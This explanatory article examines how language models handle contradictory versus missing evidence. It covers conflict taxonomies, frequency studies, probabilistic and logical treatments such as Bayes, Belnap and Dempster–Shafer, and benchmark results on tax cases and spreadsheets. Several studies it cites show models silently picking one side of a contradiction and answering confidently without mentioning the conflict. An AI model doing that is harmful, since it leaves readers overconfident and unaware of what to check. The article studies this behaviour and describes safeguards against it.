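# Conflicting Evidence as a Test of Model Reliability

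## What is conflicting evidence, and how does it differ from missing evidence?

Conflicting evidence consists of two or more pieces of available information that cannot all be true, or that support incompatible answers. Missing evidence is the absence of information needed to answer a question. Historians, doctors, courts and intelligence analysts have long dealt with both. Both problems now also arise for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to answer questions from documents, which can leave out needed information or contradict each other.

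Suppose someone gives a model the file on a cargo ship's voyage and asks what day the ship docked.

- In one version, the file holds a single report, from the port, which gives Monday.
- In another, the file holds no report of the docking.
- In the last, the file holds two reports. The port's gives Monday and the shipping agent's gives Wednesday.

A single report supports an answer, and without it the evidence is missing. A second report that contradicts the first adds evidence but reduces certainty. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), a study of how models handle defective tax cases, describes a contradiction as over-specified and a gap as under-specified.

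If the file is empty, the sensible response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or asking for clarification because the evidence does not settle the question. If the file contains two conflicting reports, the model has more options. It can answer "Monday", which is *silent resolution*, meaning that it chooses one side of a contradiction and answers without mentioning the contradiction. (How probable Monday is, given both reports, depends on how trustworthy each source is.) It can *report the contradiction* by telling the reader that the evidence disagrees and on what point, with or without giving an answer. It can also abstain, but abstaining does not always tell the reader about the contradiction. If the model replies "I cannot determine the date" when the file contains two reports, the reader will probably conclude that nobody recorded the date, even though two people did.

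Agreement also requires more than one report. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a paper on choosing sets of documents for search systems, makes this a grading rule. The grader scores a set's consistency from 0 to 4 only if at least two of its documents make a checkable claim about the same fact. Otherwise the grader leaves the score blank, and may not give a 4 just because no documents contradict each other.

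Examples of silent resolution are easy to find. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues describe asking the search chatbot Perplexity in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable documents with differing views but replied that "it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated", without mentioning exceptions such as allergies. For *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers planted two incompatible answers in texts of about 1,000 words. In response to almost every query, the models gave one answer without mentioning the other. This was partly because the prompt demanded only a full name. But when the researchers dropped that demand in some settings, the models still failed to mention a large majority of the planted conflicts.

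### How evidence reaches a language model

A language model has two sources of information. The first is its learned knowledge. Training on a very large body of text encodes a great deal of factual knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This knowledge stays fixed after training, so it goes out of date. The second source is the context, which is everything in the model's input when it answers. In the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, whose vocabulary much later work has adopted, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) count the user's prompt, the earlier conversation, web documents and tool output as context.

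Models often receive documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches text that looks relevant and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. Agents, which are models that can act through tools, fetch documents themselves. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested a set-up in which each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract, or snippet. The model then chose whether to answer, search again or open a page. Much of what such a model reads is therefore snippets, without the surrounding text that might explain an apparent disagreement.

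Machine-learning researchers call a disagreement among these sources a *knowledge conflict*, and Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- **Input against learned knowledge** ("context-memory conflict"). Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give the example of a model that has learned that a boulder from an asteroid ejection carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The user then supplies a passage that attributes them to the gravitational pull of Mars.
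- **Input against input** ("inter-context conflict"). The two reports on the ship are of this kind. The clash can also sit inside one document, as when a privacy policy makes a promise in one paragraph and takes it back in another.
- **Learned knowledge against itself** ("intra-memory conflict"). The model gives one answer to a question and a different answer to a rewording of it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

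Other papers classify conflicts slightly differently. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, adds a category for disagreement between models. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a large test set, uses "retrieved conflict" for what Xu and colleagues call context-memory conflict.

When two documents in the input disagree, the reader can check both. When a document conflicts with the model's learned knowledge, the reader can see only the document, and when the learned knowledge itself is inconsistent, the reader can see neither side. Conflict between input documents is also the closest match to an analyst comparing two reports, and it is the kind that matters for the comparison between contradictions and gaps.

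### Near relations

Many statements that seem to contradict each other don't. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of search results that disagree, offers a practical test, which is whether one person could reasonably agree with all of the statements at once. Someone could accept both "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" as dates for the Titanic's departure, since they differ only in precision. Someone could also accept both "Confidential Informant" and "Circle Inspector" as meanings of "CI" in police work.

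The police example is a case of *ambiguity*, where the question itself is unclear. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses the example "capital of Georgia", which can be Tbilisi or Atlanta depending on which Georgia the speaker means. Names can also be ambiguous. One example in CONFLICTBANK pairs evidence about the actress Anne Hathaway with invented evidence about a science-fiction writer of the same name. If the port's report and the agent's report are about two ships with the same name, both can be right.

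A *false premise* is also a fault in the question. Suppose the ship turned back at sea and never docked, and every document in the file agrees on this. The evidence is complete and consistent, but the question assumes an event that did not happen.

A *superseded fact* was once true but no longer is. A Google search for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage returned pages that gave 35, 37 and 38, which Cattan and colleagues attribute to the pages' different publication dates. Such pages contradict each other when undated, but adding the dates makes the conflict *resolvable*, meaning that the available evidence is enough to settle it. To avoid resolvable conflicts, Sadowski and Chudziak planted conflicting categories in their tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately in the same year. They avoided conflicting numbers because two different incomes for one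 taxpayer can read as an update or an approximation.

In a *difference of opinion*, there may be no fact to get wrong. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how arguments sway models on 107 contentious issues, such as whether golf is a sport. They define an issue as a question whose two possible responses are a matter of opinion. Differences of opinion are not always separated from factual disagreements. Cattan and colleagues put opinions and research findings in one category, which includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", although the second question has a factual answer.

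*Contradictory instructions* are not evidence, because an instruction is neither true nor false. If a model is told both "reply in English" and "reply in French", the right choice depends on who has the authority to give the order. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines clashes between an agent's memory and its "procedural skills", which are stored routines for carrying out tasks. The paper treats these clashes as a special case of input-against-input conflict, though a routine is at least partly an instruction.

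Some contradictions are firmer than others. A taxpayer can't file both jointly and separately for the same year. But "has a child" and "has no dependents" can both be true despite appearing to conflict, because US tax law counts a child as a dependent only if the child passes tests of age, residency and support. Sadowski and Chudziak call this looser kind of contradiction defeasible. A model that doesn't flag it may be applying the law more accurately than the person who planted it.

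### How often sources disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues write in the ConflictScore paper that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions (factual questions on any subject), even when the question is unambiguous. They cite an earlier study with the same first author, which they date to 2025 but which first appeared in October 2024.

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) took 1,510 questions that an existing dataset labels unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. One paid annotator per question considered the results one at a time and noted whether they yielded more than one possible answer. The results did so for 29%, 19% and 25% of the questions in the three parts of the dataset, or about 25% overall. The 25% figure is therefore sound to cite, but "contradictory" is too strong a word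 for it, because the paper counts any two different answers as a conflict and notes that this definition is looser than the usual one for contradiction.

The texts were also snippets, which can make compatible answers look contradictory. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, the snippets for the question "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles made clear that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. And when one member of Liu and Ning's team relabelled 50 of the questions, agreement with the annotators on whether a conflict existed was reasonable but imperfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). So a page of search results offers rival answers to a plain factual question roughly a quarter of the time, though the share with a real contradiction is probably lower.

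Higher rates of conflict tend to come from selected material. Cattan and colleagues found conflicts in 297 of 458 queries (65%), but they chose queries likely to produce them and warn that the share does not reflect search engines in general. Their total includes 115 cases of complementary information, without which the share falls to 40%. Only five of the 458 queries involved misinformation. *Privacy Washing* (2026) confirmed at least one internal contradiction in the privacy policies of 57 out of 142 companies (40%), but an automatic filter had already selected those 142 from a collection of 238. The confirmed share of the full collection is 24%, though the filter may have missed some contradictions.

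Selvam and Ghosh ran 100 deliberately hard questions through three commercial search services. Depending on the service, 21% to 28% of the questions returned at least one snippet that contradicted the correct answer, although such snippets made up only 2% to 4% of all those shown. But two of the services each showed a snippet supporting the correct answer for only 16 of the 100 questions, and the third did so for 30. A model could easily have seen a wrong answer without any snippet that contradicted it, so the 21% to 28% figure doesn't exactly measure how often the evidence conflicted.

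Carefully edited sources also contradict themselves. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. An AI system searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 possible cases. A check by hand confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the facts, with an interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. This is a minimum, since the system can overlook contradictions. In a larger collection of such cases, over half were numerical, and many of those differed by one, typically in a year. The same team found that 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, the dataset from which Liu and Ning's team took their "unambiguous" questions, contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia.

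Missing and conflicting evidence can also occur in the same set of records. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) compares doctors' and nurses' notes with the structured tables in the same hospital records. In some cases, the table has an entry that contradicts the note, often about when something happened or how long it lasted. In a similar share of cases, the table has no entry.

### The claim, and three meanings of harm

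Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases suggest that contradictory evidence may harm a model's judgment more than missing evidence does. When the researchers removed a necessary fact, the four most accurate models gave the intact case's answer less than 2% of the time. When the researchers added a contradictory fact instead, the same models gave that answer 63% to 76% of the time, without indicating that anything was wrong.

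Whether that does more harm depends on what "harm" means. It can mean a *wrong answer*. The three models that Liu, Ning and colleagues tested matched the reference answer about 9 to 17 percentage points less often on questions with conflicting search results. The conflict may not be the cause, though. Questions that begin with "how" drew conflicting results almost twice as often as questions that begin with "who", and the "how" questions may be harder.

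It can also mean a *defect that goes unnoticed*, in which case the answer may still be correct. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to one question, all of which give the year 1945. One ignores contrary evidence that the search found, and another cites the contrary evidence as if it were support. A test that checks only the final answer gives all four full marks.

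It can also mean *unwarranted confidence*, an answer that sounds surer than the evidence allows. Perplexity's advice on vaccination is an example. Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which disagreement among the passages hardly changed the models' confidence, although those models belong to a much earlier generation.

A model can answer correctly and still hide a conflict in its evidence. Suppose a file holds two reports, one giving Monday as the day a ship docked and the other giving Wednesday, and Monday is correct. A model that reads both and answers "Monday" is right, but its reader doesn't learn that the reports disagree. A model that describes the disagreement and then backs Wednesday is wrong, but its reader knows what to check. If the file is empty and the model answers "Monday" anyway, it has made up the date, and a reader who asks for the source will find that there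 is none. When the file holds both reports, a reader who asks for the source of "Monday" gets a genuine document with that date, so the request doesn't reveal the conflict.

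## What should an ideal reasoner conclude from a contradiction?

In probability theory, an ideal reasoner assigns a probability to every possible answer and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The reasoner multiplies each answer's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

To apply the rule to the ship, suppose it docked on either Monday or Wednesday, and each day has a prior probability of 0.5. The port and the shipping agent are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

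- If the file is empty, the probability of Monday stays at 0.5.
- If the file holds only the port's report of Monday, the probability is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.
- If the file also holds the agent's report of Wednesday, Monday requires the port to be right and the agent wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1. Wednesday requires the reverse, 0.1 × 0.9. The two products are equal, so the probability of Monday is 0.5.

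A balanced contradiction should therefore do a perfect reasoner no more harm than an empty file. This is also true of larger files. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give a formula for the probability of a hypothesis after n reports in its favour and m against it:

probability = h / (h + (1 − h) × (q/p)ⁿ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵐ)

In this formula, h is the prior, and p and q are the chances that a source reports the hypothesis when it is true and when it is false, respectively. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, only the difference between n and m matters. Ten reports of Monday against ten of Wednesday give Monday a probability of 0.5, and eleven against ten give it 0.9, the same as one unopposed report.

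In many contradictions, one source is more reliable than the other. Suppose the port says Monday and is right 90% of the time, while the agent says Wednesday and is right 70% of the time. The products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for Monday and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for Wednesday, so the probability of Monday is about 0.79. The reasoner is much better off with these conflicting reports than with none.

Conflicting reports from two equally good sources may not cancel out if one kind of error is more common than the other. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of ill patients but also gives a positive result for 30% of healthy ones. If a patient takes it twice and gets one positive and one negative result, the formula gives a 0.3 probability of illness, down from a prior of 0.5. The negative result is stronger evidence because the test misses few ill patients but wrongly flags many healthy ones.

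### The cost of silently picking a side

A reader who hears only "Monday, according to the port" will reasonably put the probability of Monday at 0.9. If the file also holds an equally good report of Wednesday, the evidence warrants only 0.5. The Brier score measures the loss of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false), so lower scores are better. Stating 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for stating 0.5.

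The difference of 0.16 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.5, and the penalty for misstating a probability is always calculated this way. A model that invented the port's report when the file was empty would also score 0.41, because the penalty depends on the overstatement, whichever defect caused it.

Silently following the better of two unequal sources worsens the expected score much less. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, stating 0.9 when about 0.79 is warranted adds only about 0.01. So a test that scores only the stated probabilities would barely penalise silent resolution when one source is clearly better.

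### What a contradiction reveals about the sources

The calculations so far take the accuracy of each source as known. In practice, readers have to estimate it, and a contradiction is evidence about it. Suppose each source has a 0.8 chance of being good (always right) and a 0.2 chance of being poor (guessing between the two days). Its overall accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a model of this kind, in which an unreliable source is no better than a coin flip.

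Two such sources can contradict each other in three ways:

- The port is good, and the agent is poor and guesses wrong: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08.
- The agent is good, and the port is poor and guesses wrong: 0.08.
- Both are poor and their guesses differ: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02.

These add up to 0.18. Cases where the port is good account for 0.08 of that, so the chance that it is good falls from 0.8 to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Its expected accuracy on the next question falls from 0.9 to about 0.72. Both figures fall by the same amount for the agent. An empty file would have left them unchanged. If the two reports had agreed, the chance that the port is good would have risen to about 0.88.

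We can also reach 0.44 by considering how surprising the port's report is. After the agent reports Wednesday, the probability of Monday is only 0.1, so the port's report of Monday is surprising. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) explains that surprising claims should reduce trust in whoever makes them. In its experiments, people read claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed to a nurse or to a drug addict. They revised their view of a source according to how expected its claim was, and gave more weight to claims from sources they trusted.

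Collins and colleagues compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, which allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. The right response to such a source is to believe the opposite of what it claims. Contradictions can push a source's expected accuracy below 0.5 in Olsson and Angere's model, but not in Bovens and Hartmann's, however many there are.

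Resolving a contradiction without reporting it discards all of this information. If the port's next report is about whether the cargo was damaged, a reader who heard only "Monday" will give that report a probability of 0.9 when 0.72 is warranted. If a dated photograph later proves that the ship docked on Monday, a reader who knew about both reports can raise the probability that the port is a good source to 0.89. That reader can also conclude that the agent was guessing, since a good source is never wrong, while a reader who never heard of the agent's report learns nothing about the agent.

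### Gaps and contradictions in logic

Classical logic treats the two defects very differently. Removing a premise only limits what a reasoner can derive, and every conclusion that did not depend on that premise still stands. But from premises that contradict each other, a reasoner can derive any statement at all. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. If a computer stored both reports about the ship as facts, the derivation could go like this:

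1. The ship docked on Monday (from the port's report).
2. The ship did not dock on Monday (from the agent's report of Wednesday).
3. The ship docked on Monday or it was carrying gold. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is.
4. The ship was carrying gold. This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first half of line 3.

A careful reasoner avoids the problem by storing what each source reported rather than storing each report's content as fact. "The port reported Monday" and "the agent reported Wednesday" are both true, and nothing absurd follows from them. The Bayesian calculation works this way, but it also fails if the reasoner treats both sources as infallible. Each day then gets a probability of zero, and rescaling the probabilities means dividing zero by zero.

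The American logician Nuel Belnap proposed another solution in 1977. He imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people, who are mostly trustworthy but may disagree. In his logic, a statement has one of four values, which record what the computer has been told about it: only that it is true, only that it is false, nothing, or both. "The ship docked on Monday" has the value "nothing" when the file is empty and "both" when the file contains the two opposed reports.

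Belnap's logic also blocks the derivation about the gold. The computer has been told that the ship docked on Monday and that it did not, so lines 2 and 3 both count as told true, but nobody has told it anything about gold. Since the premises can count as told true when the conclusion does not, the step to line 4 is invalid. The contradiction about the day remains on record without affecting unrelated questions.

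However, the four values are coarse. "Both" covers one report against one, ten against one, and a port that is right 90% of the time against an agent that is right 70% of the time. Belnap's logic records that sources disagree but does not help settle the disagreement.

### Measuring ignorance and conflict separately

A Bayesian probability has the opposite weakness. It reflects the weight of each source, but 0.5 can mean either that there is no evidence or that strong evidence points both ways. Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these cases by letting a reasoner leave some belief uncommitted.

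In the conference talk *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) uses the example of a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9. Betty tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, this is true, and if she is unreliable, it may still be true. Her testimony therefore justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that the limb fell and 0 that it did not, with the remaining 0.1 uncommitted.

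Now a second witness, Sally, who is just as likely to be reliable, tells him that no limb fell. This contradiction rules out the possibility that both are reliable, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The remaining possibilities are that only Betty is reliable (0.09), only Sally is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). Dividing each by their total of 0.19 gives a degree of belief of 9/19 that the limb fell and 9/19 that it did not, with 1/19 uncommitted.

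Haenni and Hartmann point out that this calculation yields two measures. *Ignorance* is the uncommitted belief, 1/19 in this case. *Conflict* is the probability that the contradiction ruled out, 0.81. The table applies both measures to the ship, with two sources that are each reliable with probability 0.9.

| What the file holds | Bayesian probability of Monday | Belief in Monday | Belief in Wednesday | Ignorance | Conflict |
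|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Port: Monday | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both: Monday | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Port: Monday, agent: Wednesday | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The first and last rows have the same Bayesian probability, but the empty file has total ignorance and no conflict, while the contradictory file has little ignorance and high conflict. A Bayesian can distinguish the two by also tracking how much to trust each source, whereas Dempster–Shafer theory includes the distinction in its result.

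The figures depend on the witnesses being independent. Shafer imagines Betty and Sally both testifying that they heard a burglar, though the noise of a dog could have misled them both. Because they share this source of error, he has to weigh the possibility that there was a dog before he can combine their evidence.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The usual way to combine evidence in this theory is Dempster's rule. It multiplies the beliefs from each source, discards contradictory combinations, and scales up the rest to total 1. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, objected in 1979 that discarding the conflict can produce absurd results.

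In his example, two doctors examine the same patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Their opinions combine as follows:

- Meningitis and concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which is contradictory.
- Meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is contradictory.
- Tumour and concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which is contradictory.
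- Tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is consistent.

The rule discards 0.9999 of the total and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

One reply is that the inputs are at fault. According to *Zadeh Example*, a guide to the R package dst for belief functions, the engineer Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation. Each doctor gives the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both are right about what they rule out, a tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the three diseases start out equally likely and each doctor's figures are used as the likelihoods.

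A little doubt about the doctors removes the absurdity. If each doctor's opinion has a 1% chance of being worthless, 0.01 of each doctor's belief is left uncommitted, and Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 0.015 and the other two diagnoses about 0.49 each. This seems the strongest reply, since no real doctor is infallible. But it means the rule is safe only for someone who has allowed for unreliable sources before combining them.

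Others change how the opinions combine. The guide to DST assumes that at least one doctor is right, rather than both. This gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" without dividing it between the two, and limits the tumour's probability to at most about 0.02. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets kept Dempster's multiplication but dropped the scaling, so the 0.9999 remains in the result as a sign that something is wrong, possibly that the true disease is not on the list.

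Shafer has defended the scaling step as ordinary conditioning, which means ruling out what the evidence has shown to be impossible. In his 1992 *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he says that the rule requires independent sources and no systematic bias in how their messages interact. On this view, the conflict has no further role once the impossible combinations are eliminated. That is a good reason to leave it out of the calculation, but it doesn't justify hiding the conflict from readers of the result.

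Critics of the theory prefer to average the opinions. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han designed an electronic circuit with three lights, one for each diagnosis. Two sub-circuits represented the doctors. Each sent 90% of its current to its own light and 10% to the tumour light. When both were on, the lights received about 45%, 45% and 10% of the current. The researchers conclude that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. But currents from two branches add up, so the circuit could only have produced an average, and its result does not show that evidence should combine in the same way. If two independent doctors both gave meningitis a 0.9 probability, the average would still be 0.9, although their agreement should raise the probability.

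A more troubling example from Dezert and colleagues does not end in certainty. Suppose that one doctor gives 0.6 to meningitis and 0.4 to "meningitis or concussion". The other gives 0.7 to a tumour and 0.2 to "meningitis or concussion", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The conflict is 0.7, yet Dempster's rule returns exactly the first doctor's opinion, 0.6 and 0.4. The cause is again a hidden zero, since the first doctor left no room for a tumour. Anyone who sees only the combined figures cannot tell that the doctors disagreed, so the formula has resolved the conflict silently. Dempster's rule does calculate the conflict, and printing it next to the answer would be enough to warn the reader.

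### When silence is evidence

An empty file leaves a reasoner where they started only if it is equally likely to be empty whichever answer is true. If the port's office records every arrival on Mondays but closes on Wednesdays, an empty log is evidence for a Wednesday arrival.

A missing record can be especially informative about whether something happened at all. Suppose the ship had a 0.5 chance of docking and the port's log has no entry for it. If the log records 95% of arrivals and never lists a ship that didn't arrive, the probability that the ship docked falls to about 0.05. If the log is a sample that records only 10% of arrivals, the probability falls only to 0.47.

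A source's silence about a fact is evidence only if the source could have reported it. Shafer discusses an old puzzle in which one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, each with probability one third. Art persuades a guard who knows the outcome to name a prisoner who will be released. The guard may not reveal Art's own fate, and he names Carl. If the guard would have chosen at random between Bob and Carl when both were safe, Art's chance of execution is still one third, not the one half he might expect. The guard's silence about Art is uninformative because he could never have named Art, but he could have named Bob, so his silence about Bob raises Bob's chance of execution to two thirds.

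*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for reading documents. If a record does not mention something, a reader may answer "no" only if the record is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". The paper's example is the question of whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown".

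The researchers tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, on 2,500 pairs of cases they had written. The cases in each pair had the same question and facts and differed only in the coverage of the record. With a plain prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the record did not settle the question, and wrongly answered "unknown" in 22%, 12% and 1% of the cases where it did. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the wrong "no" answers to 28%, 12% and 25%. But when the type of source only implied that a record was partial, the models correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time across the four main ways of prompting them.

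These errors matter for any comparison between gaps and contradictions, because when a fact is missing, the right answer can be "no" or "unknown", depending on whether the record is complete. A test that counts abstaining as the right answer whenever a fact is missing would penalize a model for correctly answering "no" from a complete record.

A missing record can also contradict a report. Suppose the agent, who is right 90% of the time, reports that the ship docked, but the log, which captures 95% of arrivals, has no entry for it. The agent's report alone would make the probability that the ship docked 0.9. The missing entry lowers it to about 0.31, even though nothing in the file expressly denies the docking.

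## Do models fail more often on contradictions than on gaps?

In tests that two teams published in August and September 2026, language models declined to answer much more often when information was missing than when it was contradictory. Each team took tasks with known answers, deleted needed information from some and added contradictory information to others. An ideal reasoner, by contrast, would be no worse off with evenly balanced contradictory evidence than with no evidence.

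Models probably do fail more often on contradictions than on gaps, but some features of the tests exaggerate the difference. The difference also depends on the task. When researchers ask a model to check its evidence rather than answer from it, the model catches most contradictions.

### The tax cases

Sadowski and Chudziak started with 91 short cases about US federal income tax. Each case describes a household's circumstances and asks how much tax someone owes. The researchers made 78 incomplete versions by removing a number that the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income. They made 108 contradictory versions by adding a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact about marital status (49 versions), filing status (38) or dependents (21). The contradictory versions come from 59 of the cases, with up to five versions per case.

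In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her spouse Bob earned nothing, and the two filed separately. Alice owes $6,621. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, responded to the three versions like this:

- Given the intact case, it answered $6,621.
- Given only the information that "Alice had income", it declined to answer.
- Given one sentence that has the couple filing jointly and another that has them filing separately, it answered $6,621.

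Each model was prompted to return a dollar amount, or null (an empty value) if the facts did not determine the answer. Only a null or an unreadable response counted as abstention. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Correct on intact cases | Abstained when a number was missing | Abstained when facts conflicted | Gave the intact case's answer despite the conflict |
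|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% |

Every model abstained more often on gaps than on contradictions. The difference ranged from 13 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Plus to 88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen's margin is small for samples of this size, and Qwen also handled gaps badly. In 47% of the incomplete cases it answered $0, a definite answer with no more support than any other amount.

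The columns for contradictory cases do not add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a different number. Some of those numbers may also be silent resolutions that are correct for the other side of the contradiction, such as the tax due if Alice and Bob had filed jointly.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly even on intact cases. In this set-up they answered without first reasoning step by step, and the answer format allowed only a single number, which left no room for working. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute these two models' abstentions on contradictory cases to general uncertainty. That is probably only part of the explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since it abstained on 43.2% of contradictory cases but only 16.5% of intact ones.

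### The same model as a checker

Sadowski and Chudziak then gave each model the same tax law, case and question in a separate call. This time the model had to choose one of three labels for the facts (no defect, missing or contradiction) and did not have to calculate anything.

The four accurate models labelled 75% to 83% of the contradictory cases correctly, although they had abstained on at most 15% of them when calculating the tax. GPT-5 mini had answered $6,621 for the contradictory version of Alice's case, but when labelling it, the model identified the conflict in the facts, which described the couple as filing both ways.

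The researchers used this result to build a simple safeguard, a "contradiction gate", which runs the check alongside the calculation and replaces the answer with null whenever the check returns "contradiction". With the gate, each of the six models abstained on 71–83% of the contradictory cases. The accurate models gave the intact case's figure in 11–15% of the contradictory cases, down from 63–76% without the gate.

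The gate needs one extra call to the model, and it sometimes rejects intact cases. The models wrongly found a contradiction in up to 5.5% of these cases. This reduced accuracy on them by 5.1 points for GPT-5 mini, 4.0 for Kimi K2.5, and 0.4 or less for the other models.

Wrongly flagging intact cases matters more when contradictions are rare. Kimi K2.5 caught 83% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the intact cases. If 20 files out of 1,000 contained a contradiction, a checker with those rates would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 43 intact files. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 80% and wrongly flagged none, but 91 intact cases are too few to show that its true rate of wrong flags is zero.

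The gate also returns the same null for a contradiction that the model returns for a missing number, so users learn about the contradiction only if the system shows them the checker's explanation.

Repeating the calculation is much less effective than checking. When the researchers compared the accurate models' three runs and counted any disagreement as a warning, they caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and got more false alarms. However, several of the models ran at a setting that minimises randomness, so their runs had little chance to differ.

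The checkers did best on clear contradictions. The accurate models caught 95% to 97% of the conflicts over filing status and 78% to 83% of those over marital status. They caught only 30% to 59% of the conflicts over dependents, many of which are looser and can be reconciled under tax law.

The checking results also complicate the claim that models handle gaps better than contradictions. As checkers, the models were much better at telling contradictory cases from intact ones than at telling incomplete cases from intact ones. They labelled 95% to 100% of the incomplete cases "missing", but they also gave that label to 80% of the intact cases. They labelled 77% of the contradictory cases "contradiction", and gave that label to only 2.5% of the intact cases.

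Calling an intact case incomplete was not always a mistake. The cases leave out facts that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions, and the checkers cited these omissions.

### Damaged spreadsheets

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on data analysis in *TrustDABench*. They took questions about spreadsheets and similar files from two existing test sets, then used an AI system to damage the files, or occasionally the question, so that the data no longer supported a single answer. Human experts voted on whether each task was valid, and the team kept only tasks with at least 90% of votes in favor. This left 1,205 unanswerable tasks with seven kinds of damage.

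| Damage | Type | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A needed column is absent | Deletion | 396 |
| Needed values are blank | Deletion | 282 |
| Evidence for a later step of the analysis is absent | Deletion | 121 |
| A needed file is absent | Deletion | 32 |
| Labels that show what the data refer to are absent | Deletion | 18 |
| Two different columns have the same heading | Conflict | 208 |
| Two records give different values for the same fact | Conflict | 148 |

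Eight models worked on the tasks as agents that could write and run code. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model judge then scored each final response:

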